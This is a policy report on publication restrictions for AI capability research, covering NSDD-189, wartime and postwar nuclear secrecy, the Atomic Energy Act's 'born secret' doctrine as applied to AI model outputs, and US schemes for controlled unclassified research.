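# Publication Restrictions on AI Capability Research and the Categories Between Open and Classified Work

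## Open, classified and partly restricted research

Publication restrictions on AI capability research are voluntary or compulsory rules that limit who may read new findings, when they may read them, or how much of the method they see. Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, or lets them reach a given ability with fewer resources. Examples include a new neural network design and a technique that lets an existing design learn the same task from half the data. People in the field usually contrast capability research with safety research, which aims to make systems reliable and controllable, although a single result can serve both purposes.

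Open publication and classification are both old and fairly well understood ways of handling scientific findings. Under open publication, authors release their results to anyone, without needing a government official's approval. Under classification, a government designates information as secret by law, and only people who hold a clearance and need the information for their work may see it. Other rules fall between the two and restrict a finding without making it a state secret, for example by requiring a review before the paper appears, delaying publication, removing the methods section, or limiting access to a list of approved readers. This report calls any such rule an "intermediate category".

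Interest in intermediate categories for AI research arises because neither open publication nor classification suits it well. A better training method may help a rival state or a criminal group, and open publication makes it available to everyone. But classification is a poor fit for research done mostly by civilians, often at private companies developing commercial products.

### What publication hands over

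"Publishing" in AI covers several acts. A paper explains a method and gives test results. Code lets the reader run the method and shows the small choices that papers tend to leave vague. A dataset contains the material a model learned from. A conference talk may present the main idea months before the paper does, and a researcher can pass it on in conversation or take it to a new employer without any document. A rule that applies only to papers will miss much of this.

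Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many supposedly open releases consist of weights alone, without the training data or the full code. Someone who downloads such a release can run and adapt the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Readers of a paper, by contrast, learn how to build something but don't receive anything they can run.

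That contrast is between an algorithmic insight, which is knowledge of a method for building or training AI, and the trained model the method helped produce. The two differ in ways that matter for any rule.

Published papers and released model weights help different people. Using an insight from a paper requires chips, data and engineers, so papers mainly benefit organisations that are already strong. Weights are useful to anyone with enough hardware to run them, which takes far fewer resources than training a model. A government worried about a rival state's laboratories might therefore care more about papers, while one worried about criminals might care more about weights.

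An insight also tends to stay useful longer than any given model, because a method that halves the cost of training can still apply to the better models that come later. Savings can also multiply. Two independent methods that each halve the cost will, if they work together, reduce it to a quarter.

Developers can also control weights in a way they can't control insights. They can keep the weights file on their own servers and sell access to the model's answers, so customers use the model without having a copy. An insight can't be shared this way, because anyone who understands it has it. It may fit into a paragraph, and staff who leave take it with them.

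Finally, a developer can test a finished model before release, for instance by measuring how much it helps with a cyberattack. The reviewer of a paper can only forecast what other people will build with it, perhaps by combining it with methods that do not exist yet.

Özcan and colleagues stress that developers cannot recall model weights after releasing them, and that users can remove a model's built-in safeguards with little cost or effort. Publishing a paper is similar in this respect, because its author cannot recall it and it has no safeguards to begin with.

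A rule that makes sense for models may therefore make little sense for research. An instruction to withhold a model's weights if it fails a test is workable, at least in principle, but an instruction to withhold a method if some future model that uses it would fail the test is not. US export law even had a separate listing for the weights of the most advanced models until the Commerce Department removed it in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

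### The two-category rule of 1985

The United States has had a written policy against intermediate categories for one large class of research since 21 September 1985, when President Ronald Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). Soviet-bloc intelligence services were collecting American technology, and officials and scientists had argued for years over whether to restrict unclassified work at universities. The Corson report, a 1982 study for the National Academy of Sciences, had concluded that open research was a minor source of the leakage.

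The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) defined fundamental research as basic or applied work in science and engineering, "the results of which ordinarily are published and shared broadly within ...". It distinguished this from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production, whose results are ordinarily restricted for commercial or security reasons.

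Under the policy, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control, classification is the means of control. An agency must decide whether the work needs classifying before it awards a grant or contract, and must periodically review existing awards for the same purpose. It may not restrict the conduct or reporting of unclassified fundamental research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

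Some exception of this kind was unavoidable because a president cannot repeal an act of Congress by directive. Export control law stayed in force, as did the law on Restricted Data, which is nuclear information that is secret from its creation. Read strictly, the exception allows Congress to create a category between open and classified, but does not allow an agency to create one on its own.

Opinions differed on how much the exception weakened the directive. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, an editorial from the American Institute of Physics, welcomed the directive as a milestone but conceded that its value would depend on how it was put into practice. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, was warier and identified a loophole in both the directive and the memorandum that accompanied it to Cabinet officers.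 The memorandum referred to controls under existing statutes but did not mention preserving openness or using caution in controlling unclassified information.

The Pentagon later widened the exception while reaffirming the rule. Aftergood (2008), in *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research*, reported a memorandum in which John Young, then the under secretary in charge of acquisition, promised that the department would not restrict the results of fundamental research unless they were classified, "or as otherwise required by statute, regulation, or Executive Order". The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) recorded that his successor, Ashton Carter, described classification in 2010 as "the only appropriate mechanism" but kept the longer list of exceptions. Agencies write regulations, usually under powers that Congress granted long before, and presidents sign executive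 orders without any vote. The Pentagon's wording would therefore let the executive branch create an intermediate category by itself.

According to the National Research Council's *Science and Security in a Post 9/11 World* (2007), the judgement behind this policy was that openness is valuable enough to American security and other national aims to justify the risk of helping adversaries. Whether the same is true of AI capability research is an open question, which the directive's drafters had no reason to consider.

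NSDD-189 also covers less than its reputation suggests. It applies only to federally funded research at colleges, universities and laboratories, and it does not require anyone to publish. It excludes a training method that a company develops with its own money, both because the government did not fund the work and because the work is proprietary. Companies do much of the most advanced capability research, so NSDD-189 does not protect a large part of the field from government restriction.

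### Whether the rule still holds

The directive appears to still be in force as of December 2026. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, confirmed it in November 2001, after the September 11 attacks, and the Defense Department did so again in guidance that it cleared for release in August 2025. According to COGR (2025), an association of research universities, that guidance directs officials to avoid publication reviews of fundamental research unless a statute or regulation requires them. It also creates a presumption that work funded by the department's basic research budget is fundamental, as is work funded by its applied research budget when a university performs it on campus. In March 2026 the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) described NSDD-189 as "still-current", and no revocation has become public since.

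The same lawyers think its premise is under strain, mainly because of concern about China. In January 2026 the Pentagon's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research* announced new protections against foreign influence and intellectual property theft. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, goes further. Its measures include a ban on fundamental research funding for high-risk entities, such as listed Chinese military companies. They also include automated security vetting of research proposals, with continuous monitoring of funded projects where appropriate.

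These measures govern who receives money and who takes part in research. They don't restrict publication of the results, and the August strategy still describes American research as open. The government can therefore control research much more tightly without changing the 1985 rule on publication, and so far it has done roughly that.

### Four things a restriction can change

The categories "open" and "classified" have never fully described American practice. In 2007, the National Research Council counted five mechanisms for restricting research: classification, export control, clauses in federal contracts, statutes on particular kinds of work such as research on dangerous pathogens, and self-governance by scientists. This list sorts restrictions by their legal source, but sorting them by what they limit is more useful for designing a new rule. A restriction can limit who reads the work,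 when it is published, how much detail it includes, or the author's freedom to decide about publication.

In open publication, the author decides who can read the work, when it is released and how much detail it includes. Classification takes all of these decisions away from the author. Only cleared readers can see the work, and none of its details become public until the government lifts the secrecy. An intermediate category restricts only some of the author's decisions, or restricts them less.

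A hypothetical paper illustrates the differences. Suppose a university team finds a training method that halves the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. A training run that used to need 10,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days (one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip) now needs only 5,000 for the same period. A rival with 5,000 could therefore carry out the run, and so could a consortium of public universities that could never have paid for 10,000.

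Under managed access, the team would leave the paper intact but limit who can read it. The team might deposit the text, code and settings with a body that vets applicants, and perhaps forty research groups would get access after promising not to pass the material on. The consortium could apply, and the rival would presumably be refused. But readers can keep that promise more easily for the documents than for what they learn from them. A reader who has absorbed the method will want to use it in her next project, and must then either publish work that reveals the method or restrict that work too. Over a few years, the restricted literature could grow well beyond the original paper.

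Alternatively, a restriction can delay publication, for example by twelve months, after which everyone may read the paper. Some AI developers place such embargoes on their own researchers' papers. Suppose the rival's chips allow four training runs a year without the method and eight with it. The delay means the rival does four fewer runs in the first year, but from the second year it can do all eight. The delay could be very useful if someone uses the year well, for example to fix weaknesses that the next generation of models will be able to exploit, but it achieves very little if another team publishes the same method in the third month. The authors would then also lose the credit, unless their field accepts a sealed and dated copy as proof that they were first.

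The team could also publish at once but omit some details. The barest version would report only that the cost fell by half, and on which tests. A fuller version would state the idea in a sentence or give the equations, and the complete one would add working code and every setting. Leaving out the code might delay a strong laboratory by a few weeks and stop a weak one, while leaving out the equations would slow both. Even the barest version would help the rival somewhat by showing that a twofold saving exists and is worth looking for. Omitting the method also prevents anyone outside the team from checking the result, which is a loss in a field where reported gains do not always replicate.

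The author's freedom to decide depends on who chooses the paper's audience, publication date and level of detail. At the mild end, the team consults an adviser and may ignore the advice. Stricter rules might require it to notify an office and wait sixty days, or to submit the paper to a reviewer who can order cuts or forbid publication. If the office clears the paper unchanged on the sixtieth day, readers get the full text, but the team has lost two months and the right to publish on its own judgement. When a team under no such rules chooses not to publish, the public gets nothing even though nobody has restricted the authors. In a company, the employer usually holds the decision by contract, so a government restriction may take little freedom from an individual researcher.

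Review could also bring the university team's work under export controls. Under the 1985 definition, research counts as fundamental because its results are ordinarily published and shared. The National Research Council warned that work can lose this status, and with it the exemption from export controls, if the team accepts a sponsor's right to review the paper before anyone else sees it. After agreeing to a sixty-day review meant as a light restriction on one paper, the team might then need a government licence to explain its method to a foreign student in its own laboratory.

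## Nuclear research: secrecy by subject matter

The university team in that example could choose whether to accept a review, but Congress removed that choice in nuclear research. Under American law, an idea about atomic weapons can be secret because of its subject, no matter who thinks of it. Before the government took an interest, physicists had tried a milder scheme that fell between open and classified work.

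### The physicists' own embargo

In January 1939 news reached the United States that German chemists had split the uranium atom. If each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, a chain reaction would follow, and possibly a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee at Columbia University, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to keep such results among themselves. Enrico Fermi's first response was "Nuts!", according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, a 1976 history based on the participants' papers and on interviews. Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely and considered publication basic to scientific morality.

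By mid-March the Columbia physicists had found that fission releases neutrons. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia, and then, at Szilard's urging, asked the journal to hold them. At the end of the month Szilard's allies cabled Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris a plan that combined delayed publication with managed access. Authors would submit papers as usual, to establish who was first, but journals would not print them until the danger had passed. Until then, the manuscripts would go only to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark.

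Leading British physicists and other American laboratories promised support, and the organizers recruited the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly all important American physics papers. But Joliot's team refused. They doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact, feared losing credit and the funding for work on nuclear power, and expected copies to reach Germany anyway. A mistaken American press release had also persuaded them that the main result was already public. On 22 April *Nature* printed their estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, and the Columbia group gave up and published too. Weart credits the French paper with prompting official research programmes in Britain and Germany.

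The second attempt worked better, largely because war had broken out. Szilard withheld a paper of his own on reactors in February 1940. He had suggested extra pay for young physicists who held back their work, since they had no reputation yet and needed publications most. The government's uranium committee didn't want to run a censorship scheme, and in April an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the scientists run one themselves. In June Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin set one up through a committee of the National Research Council. Journal editors agreed to send papers on fission to Breit's committee first. The committee released the harmless ones and sent the sensitive ones to a short list of researchers, with a promise of eventual publication under the original date.

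Even so, two Berkeley physicists published a paper that month describing a step towards making plutonium, which was later used in one of the first atomic bombs. According to Weart, they published it because they had not seen the connection between their work and fission. A voluntary scheme depends on authors recognising which of their results are dangerous.

### What the graphite secret was worth

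The best-known withheld result was a measurement by Fermi and Herbert Anderson of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. The reactor they had in mind needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Their low figure meant that graphite, a form of carbon, might work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, eventually persuaded him to agree.

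German physicists later measured a higher figure, gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American value might conceivably have changed the course of the war. *Security Classification of Information*, Quist's history published by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, also suggests the German programme might have gone quite differently. If they are right, withholding a piece of basic science was a striking success.

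Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, argue that these accounts are wrong. They re-examined the German reports and recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data. They found that both sides had used the same inaccurate value for how carbon scatters neutrons. Fermi's 1940 figure for absorption was 3.0 millibarns (a unit for the chance that a nucleus captures a neutron). This is close to the modern 3.15, but they attribute the agreement to experimental errors, and an American repeat in 1942 gave 4.9. In January 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg got 7.5, just under the 7.8 that another German physicist had calculated as the most a reactor could tolerate.

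Bothe had ruled out boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly, but his graphite contained it. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, detected it within months. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, its officials knew about the impurity and concluded that purer carbon was practically impossible to produce. Makers of good graphite start from petroleum coke, a residue of oil refining, and Germany was short of coke of every kind. American producers had an exceptionally pure supply from Pennsylvania.

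This seems the better account of Germany, so the standard example of secrecy misleading an enemy is much weaker than it looks. Werner Heisenberg had predicted a value of 3.0 in 1939, so the American paper would have confirmed a number the Germans already had. It might have led them to look for boron sooner, but it would not have given them the coke. Weart also believes that publication could have redirected Soviet and British work, and the evidence about German graphite doesn't settle that.

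### Born secret

After the war Congress had to decide how much of this science to keep secret. Senator Brien McMahon's first bill, introduced in December 1945, would have left basic scientific information free and restricted only "related technical information". Legislators struggled to separate the two. News of Soviet espionage in early 1946 strengthened the case for tight control, and the Atomic Energy Act, which became law on 1 August 1946, restricted both kinds of information.

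Congress defined Restricted Data as "all data concerning" making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or generating power from that material. Data could leave the category only if the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) found that publishing it would not adversely affect "the common defense and security".

This category differs from ordinary classification in two ways. Information that fits the definition is secret from the start, without an official having to decide that it is, which is why lawyers call it "born secret" or "born classified". It is also secret even if the government does not own it, did not pay for it and does not know that it exists.

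Suppose a chemist with no government ties finds a better way to produce fissionable material in her own laboratory. The Act does not forbid the work, but she may not share the result with anyone who lacks authorisation. Quist points out that someone in her position might not even be allowed to keep the result, because she has no clearance.

In 1954 Congress replaced the Act, mainly to help industry build power reactors. The definition of Restricted Data barely changed, but the AEC could now release information that posed no "undue risk", an easier test to meet. Communicating Restricted Data is a crime if the person intends to injure the United States or has reason to believe the data will be used to injure it. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop someone who is about to break the law.

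Officials have mostly relied on asking people to withhold information. In March 1950 the AEC asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed.

Regulations issued in 1998 softened the doctrine by requiring the secretary or deputy secretary of energy to decide, personally and in writing, that privately generated information is Restricted Data. The first such decision, in June 2001, concerned SILEX, a laser process for separating isotopes. Arms control advocates argued that the process raised distinctive proliferation concerns, according to FAS's *Declassification Proceeds Methodically at Energy Department*. The Department of Energy (2018) has since revised its regulations, but only Congress can change the definition of Restricted Data, under which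 a private inventor's work may be secret from birth.

### Deciding what to release

Because the wartime project had treated everything as secret, its scientists had to work out principles for letting information go. They began with the Smyth Report, the official history that the government released on 11 August 1945, days after the atomic bombings of Japan. The next chapter of Quist's *Security Classification of Information* sets out the rules for what the report could include. Each item had to pass three tests:

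- It was important for understanding the project, or of real scientific interest.
- Competent scientists already knew it, or could work it out from what they knew and from the fact that the project had succeeded.
- It had no real bearing on making bombs, or a group of 15 scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

The last test is unusually concrete. Under it, secrecy is not worthwhile if it would delay a modest competitor by a year or less. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* included some of the carbon work that had once been withheld, reporting that Fermi, Szilard and Anderson had improved the measurements of carbon's neutron absorption in the spring of 1940.

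In November 1945 a committee under the physicist Richard Tolman drew up a fuller policy. Its members, all scientists, did not believe that concealing scientific information could contribute to American security in the long term. They accepted close control if war seemed likely within five or ten years, but thought it would leave the country disastrously weaker after about twenty years. In August 1946 a group of senior reviewers wrote that "the facts of nature cannot long be kept as classified information" and that trying to keep them secret for even a year or two did the country no good.

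By 1950 the AEC had settled on a division similar to the one McMahon had failed to get into law. Basic science would be open unless it related directly to weapons, while weapon design, production and stockpiles stayed secret. When the AEC's stated principles did not cover a piece of information, officials asked whether releasing it would help the American programme more than a potential enemy's.

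The AEC also stopped reviewing every paper. From 1948 it listed fields in which researchers were unlikely to produce secrets, and laboratory directors could release work in those fields themselves. More than half of the technical papers that AEC laboratories published in 1949 came out this way. By the end of 1972, only weapons, isotope separation and naval propulsion remained classified to any significant extent.

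Most nuclear science was eventually released, but the Act's broad definition let officials decide when, and they could abuse that power. In 1947 and 1948, AEC officials kept reports of wartime radiation experiments on people secret, citing public relations and the risk of lawsuits among their reasons.

### Gas centrifuges cross part of the line

Gas centrifuges separate uranium isotopes by spinning the uranium as a gas. They can enrich uranium for power stations or bombs, so neither the AEC's rule for basic science nor its rule for weapons settled how to treat them. In 1960 the AEC adopted a classification guide for the technology after coordinating its policy with Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. Later in the decade it asked four American companies to stop private centrifuge research for which it had granted permits, and they complied.

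Governments then loosened some of the rules for commercial reasons. The three European countries had formed a joint enrichment business, URENCO, and in 1972 they asked for looser rules so that they could sell its services. In 1974 they declassified part of the technology and relabelled it "Restricted", which still required a clearance, but an easier one to get. The United States did much the same in 1978, when it was preparing to build a centrifuge plant at Portsmouth, Ohio. Secrecy raised construction costs, so officials declassified some of the information and marked it "Restricted Use".

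Officials had created the label, a category between open and classified, to save money on the Portsmouth plant building. The government cancelled the plant in 1985 but did not abolish the label until 2000. Officials were still releasing the rest of the subject piece by piece. FAS's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions, 1946-2002* describes a 2001 decision that released a single fact about how manufacturers make the rotors. After forty years the subject was only partly open, and some of it had spent about half that time in the intermediate category.

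### United States v. The Progressive

The government has gone to court only once to stop a private party from publishing Restricted Data. In 1979 the writer Howard Morland prepared an article titled "The H-Bomb Secret: How we got it – why we're telling it" for *The Progressive*, a political magazine. Zhang and Henderson's *AI "Born Secret"?* describes how Morland interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and combined what he learned with other publicly available information.

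The Energy Department sued under the Atomic Energy Act. Government lawyers conceded that the underlying science was in the public domain but argued that Morland had brought together concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". On this theory, an author can create a secret by combining facts that are individually public.

With some apprehension, Judge Warren of the federal district court granted a preliminary injunction that barred the magazine from publishing while the case continued. He also seems to have read the Act's requirement about the publisher's state of mind loosely. Once the government had shown that the information could injure the country, he more or less assumed that the publisher had reason to believe it would.

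Then essentially the same information appeared elsewhere. The government dropped the suit and the injunction ended, so no appeals court decided whether the order was lawful or whether Congress can make secret what a private citizen pieces together on his own. The case shows that a court may enforce the born-secret rule for a time, but that an injunction against one magazine achieves little when others can assemble the same material. By suing, the government also advertised that Morland had found something worth suppressing.

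### Applying the Act to AI outputs

A language model also combines scattered public material for anyone who asks. Zhang and Henderson argue that if a model's answer explains how to build a nuclear weapon, its developer may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if every source was public. They suggest that perhaps only the answers would be secret if the developer keeps the model on its own servers and filters its output. If anyone can download the weights, filtering is extremely difficult, so the weights, or the part that encodes the nuclear information, might be born secret from the moment training put the information there.

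The state-of-mind requirement might not protect developers much. Some have warned publicly that their models could soon add to nuclear and other weapons risks, as the AI company Anthropic did in October 2024. Zhang and Henderson suggest that, under Judge Warren's approach, the government could use such warnings to show that a developer had reason to expect harm. They also think the Act may override parts of state AI laws that deal with nuclear information.

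Caution is warranted because a preliminary order from one trial court binds nobody else. The 1998 regulations also required a written decision for private information, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that weights become secret unnoticed during training. Developers who want to obey the law face a practical problem as well. To test whether a model can produce Restricted Data, someone has to prompt it and recognise a correct answer, but a successful test creates information that the uncleared tester may not share. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set thresholds and a clear procedure for such tests. They also wonder whether restricting information is the right tool if ordinary people will soon have models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets.

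The Act's subject matter is the bigger limitation for capability research. The Act covers nuclear information in a model's output but not a paper on how to train a better model, even if later models trained with that method could reconstruct a weapon design. Controlling the paper would require a new law.

### How far the analogy goes

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, call the Atomic Energy Act "a ready precedent" for such a law, but accept that no agency has the authority today and that Congress would have to grant it explicitly. Treaty drafters have also cited the Act. Whether a copy of it would work for AI depends on how closely AI resembles nuclear physics in 1946.

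The resemblance is closest for physical material. Mark and Scher compare chips to fissile material and algorithmic advances to nuclear science. Training the most advanced models takes very large numbers of specialised chips, and the graphite story suggests that a shortage of materials can hold back a rival who understands the science. But chips are commercial products, and a great deal of capability research aims to reduce how many a developer needs. The nearest nuclear counterpart to that research is isotope separation, which makes the scarce material easier to get and which the AEC still classified in 1972. On this analogy, a government would allow publication of most AI science and restrict the methods that make training cheaper. Those methods also have the most obvious commercial value, and commercial pressure loosened the rules on centrifuges.

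The comparison with AI is much weaker for the weapon itself. Congress could define Restricted Data by naming atomic weapons, which had already been used. Reviewers could then ask whether a finding had any real bearing on making one, and often it had none. A general AI training method, by contrast, may contribute to cyberattacks, medical research and translation software. A law on "all data concerning" the design of advanced AI would cover the ordinary work of a large industry, but limiting it to named dangers would leave out most of the research that contributes to them.

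Voluntary secrecy needs the cooperation of nearly everyone in a field, so it is harder to maintain when more people are involved. Szilard's plan failed even though only the groups in Paris and at Columbia were doing the decisive experiment in early 1939. Researchers at many companies and universities work on AI training methods, and they can post papers online without going through a journal editor. The Smyth Report's last test also complicates the case for secrecy in AI. The wartime rule-makers would have seen little point in hiding a method that fifteen competent people with access to enough chips could find within a year, and a good deal of AI research may fall into that class.

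Finally, the government had a monopoly on nuclear research in 1946. The AEC controlled the field, and companies needed its permission to see secret data, which helps to explain why the centrifuge firms stopped work when asked. AI developers, by contrast, pay for their own research and already hold the results. A born-secret rule would require their employees to seek security clearances to discuss their own inventions.

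Mark and Scher acknowledge that AI has much lower physical barriers to entry than nuclear weapons, and conclude that only a robust classification scheme could make secrecy enforceable. But low barriers also make independent rediscovery easier, which shortens the useful life of any secret the scheme protects. One government also could not maintain secrecy alone. Centrifuge technology involved far fewer countries than AI does, yet the Europeans relaxed their rules in 1974 to win customers, and Washington relaxed its own four years later.

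## Unclassified but restricted: government attempts at a middle category

The "Restricted Use" label on centrifuge information applied to one technology that had been secret. American officials and their advisers have also considered a broader category for sensitive but unclassified research. The idea has come back repeatedly since 1982, usually over objections from universities, and no version of it has become a general rule for research.

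### The gray area of 1982

The category is usually called the "gray area", a term from the Corson report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (National Academies, 1982). The panel, led by former Cornell University president Dale Corson, wanted most university research to be free of any restriction and accepted that the government should classify a little of it. It used "gray areas" for the few areas where research was sensitive but classification was not appropriate.

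The panel had looked hard for leaks through universities. It found a serious flow of technology to the Soviet Union, some of which had damaged American security. But officials could show it no documented case, among the significant losses it examined closely, that resulted directly from open scientific communication. The panel was confident that more had leaked through legal equipment purchases, espionage, illegal trade and resale by foreign recipients. It also thought Soviet weapons designers were too conservative, and too cut off from Soviet scientists, to use new research quickly.

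This evidence rests on documented cases, so it probably understates how much information the Soviet Union got from American journals. Equipment sales leave records, but an engineer reading a journal would have left none. The panel itself had no doubt that a substantial volume of information had passed through open channels.

The panel worried more about know-how, the practical steps that turn a scientific principle into a product. People learn it by working in a laboratory for a long time, and rarely from a paper or a short conversation, so the panel was more concerned about who joined a project than about who read the results.

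The panel recommended no restrictions of any kind on university research unless the technology met all four of these conditions:

- It is developing rapidly, and the time from basic science to application is short.
- It has identifiable direct military applications, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves techniques of process or production.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
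- The United States is the only source of information about it, or the other possible sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

Research on monoclonal antibodies (laboratory-made proteins that bind to a chosen target) failed this test because, although the field was moving fast, the panel saw no way for it to produce a significant military advance. The science behind aerodynamic design also failed, because it was changing too slowly to give anyone a near-term advantage. The panel's most visible example of a gray area was part of microelectronics.

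For gray areas, the panel preferred research contract terms to export regulations because researchers would know the limits in advance. The contract could bar nationals of designated countries from taking a direct part in the project, but not from the university's buildings or classes. The government could ask the university to report any such people who tried to join the project, but not to monitor them. The contract could also require researchers to send certain manuscripts to the funding agency when they sent them to a publisher. The agency would then have sixty days to seek changes, which the university could refuse. The government would keep its power to classify work it had funded, so an agency could still stop a paper if it objected strongly enough. The panel also wanted the government to regularly tally the restrictions it imposed.

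The hypothetical training method that halves the cost of a run would easily meet two of the four conditions, because AI research reaches products quickly and a training method is a production technique for something with civilian and military uses. Reviewers would have to forecast whether it would give a rival a significant military advantage in the near term. The condition about sources is the hardest to meet, because Chinese laboratories also do advanced AI research. If one of them already has the method, the paper falls outside the gray area. A reviewer who applied all four conditions would probably not restrict most AI papers.

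President Reagan's 1985 directive cited the Corson report but did not adopt its gray area.

### Labels for unclassified information

Federal agencies already had informal labels for information they wanted to protect without classifying, such as "For Official Use Only" and "sensitive but unclassified". Each agency decided what to mark and how to protect it. The labels reached university researchers mainly through contract clauses that limited publication or excluded foreign staff. There was no general penalty for disclosure, so unless a particular statute protected the information, someone who ignored a label risked only discipline at work or the loss of a contract.

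After the September 11 attacks, universities reported seeing the label "sensitive but unclassified" more often. In 2002 the presidents of the National Academies asked the government not to use such "poorly defined categories." The National Research Council later recounted their argument that vague criteria leave scientists and enforcement officials deeply uncertain, which stifles research and weakens security.

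The council also described how restrictions affected research on networks of small wireless sensors. In the mid-1990s the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded open work on these networks, and a strong academic community grew up around it. DARPA later moved to classify or otherwise restrict the technology, and academic research on its security uses dwindled. Scientific projects with other funding later revealed limitations in the original military concept. The example suggests that the restrictions deprived the military of useful criticism, although it doesn't separate the effect of classification from that of milder limits.

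Restrictions can also reach universities through companies. A defence contractor may accept publication limits that suit its own work and then have to pass them on to a university it hires. One speaker told the council that a basic research contract in aerospace fell through because the agency would not drop such a clause for the university's part of the work.

The government then tried to standardize the labels. *Fundamental Research Security* (2019), by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, traces the attempt to a Bush administration memorandum of 9 May 2008, which introduced a single label, Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI), to replace the informal ones. In November 2010 President Obama replaced the memorandum with Executive Order 13556, complaining of an "inefficient, confusing patchwork" of agency policies. The National Archives oversees the system and keeps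 a public registry of categories. By 2019 there were 125 of them, including "Pesticide Producer Survey" and "Campaign Funds".

An agency may label information as controlled unclassified information (CUI) only where a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits the agency to protect it. The label covers information that the government holds, or that others create or hold on its behalf, so a company that develops a training method for itself with its own money is not producing CUI. The rules do not generally make disclosure a crime, but agencies can discipline their own staff, contractors can lose their contracts, and some categories carry penalties under the statutes that protect them.

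JASON found that no category in the registry dealt directly with the conduct of academic research. The closest was "Export Controlled Research", which the registry described roughly as the systematic study of materials and sources to reach new conclusions, a description broad enough to include historical research.

The Defense Department has another set of labels, called distribution statements, for technical documents it produces or pays for. The office responsible for a document chooses one of six. Statement A allows public release and appears on the cover of JASON's report. Statement B limits the document to US government agencies, and C adds their contractors. D limits it to the Defense Department and its contractors, and E to the department alone. Under F, the responsible office decides who else may see it. A contractor who ignores the statement may be in breach of contract, and criminal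 penalties can apply if the document also contains export-controlled data.

Distribution statements show that a government can run a graded system of access to unclassified technical work, at least when it has done or paid for the work.

### Pentagon memos and JASON's advice

Seven weeks after the Bush administration introduced the Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) category, John Young issued a memorandum telling the Pentagon not to restrict unclassified fundamental research. He also told agencies not to manage such research in ways that would lead to publication limits or restrictions on foreign researchers. Aftergood noted that research institutions had been complaining about both.

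Ashton Carter's memorandum of 24 May 2010 was nearly identical. *DoD Affirms Policy on Open Research* (Aftergood, 2010) reports that Carter also told managers not to structure unclassified awards for fundamental research in ways that made them subject to export controls. Aftergood found no evident reason for repeating the policy. Perhaps some contracting officers had not followed it the first time. Both memoranda also allowed restrictions required by an executive order, and within six months an executive order governed CUI. That order did not itself make any research sensitive, but it gave officials a standard label to use when another rule did.

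Nine years later the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, asked JASON whether some fundamental research needed more control. JASON advised against using new CUI categories to put "intermediate-level boundaries" around research areas. It thought the label could work for medical records, student records and export-controlled information, where other laws already defined what to protect. If a research area needed protection, JASON advised the government to define it narrowly and classify it.

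Classification is harder to use than this advice implies. In FAS's *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem*, a former assistant director for research security at the White House science office says that no official at NSF or the National Institutes of Health has the authority to classify new information. They have to refer it to another agency, which the former official has heard almost never happens. So two large funders of university research can rarely use classification in practice. This may be one reason restrictions on unclassified research keep returning.

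The idea of a middle category returned in 2022, when Congress used the CHIPS and Science Act to demand more protection for sensitive research. To meet one of the law's requirements, NSF commissioned a second study from JASON. *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* (2024) noted that the country was discussing a gray area again after forty years. This time JASON accepted that some unclassified projects are sensitive. It advised NSF to identify them one by one instead of keeping a comprehensive list of sensitive fields, because two projects in the same sub-field can carry very different risks.

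JASON defined a sensitive project as one where releasing information could have a "significant, direct, and predictable impact on national security". A new method for guiding a missile would presumably qualify. A cheaper way of training general AI models might eventually affect national security more, but its effects would be indirect and hard to predict. Most capability research would therefore remain open under this definition.

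Controls are also expensive. JASON estimated, in a passage quoted by FAS, that security could add $1–3 million a year to a research programme that already cost $1–3 million, roughly doubling its cost. The estimate draws on figures from one university and includes an office building with access control adequate for classified work, so it may overstate the cost of protecting CUI alone. JASON also called such controls "a rather blunt and ineffective tool", according to Science|Business.

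NSF had difficulty judging research project by project. When it tried JASON's scoring system, it found that proposals lacked some of the information needed to apply it. NSF (2024) described plans to use a decision tree instead, with a pilot in quantum information science. Although the scheme was designed to avoid lists of fields, the pilot used a list of quantum keywords to decide which proposals to look at first.

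### Green, yellow and red fields

A more recent proposal would again sort research by field. Wagner and Simon (2026) propose a voluntary scheme in *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration*, written for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint. They believe blanket suspicion of work with Chinese scientists is harming American research, including in fields where China now leads. They want scientific societies and universities to agree on which collaborations are safe, with government officials advising but not deciding.

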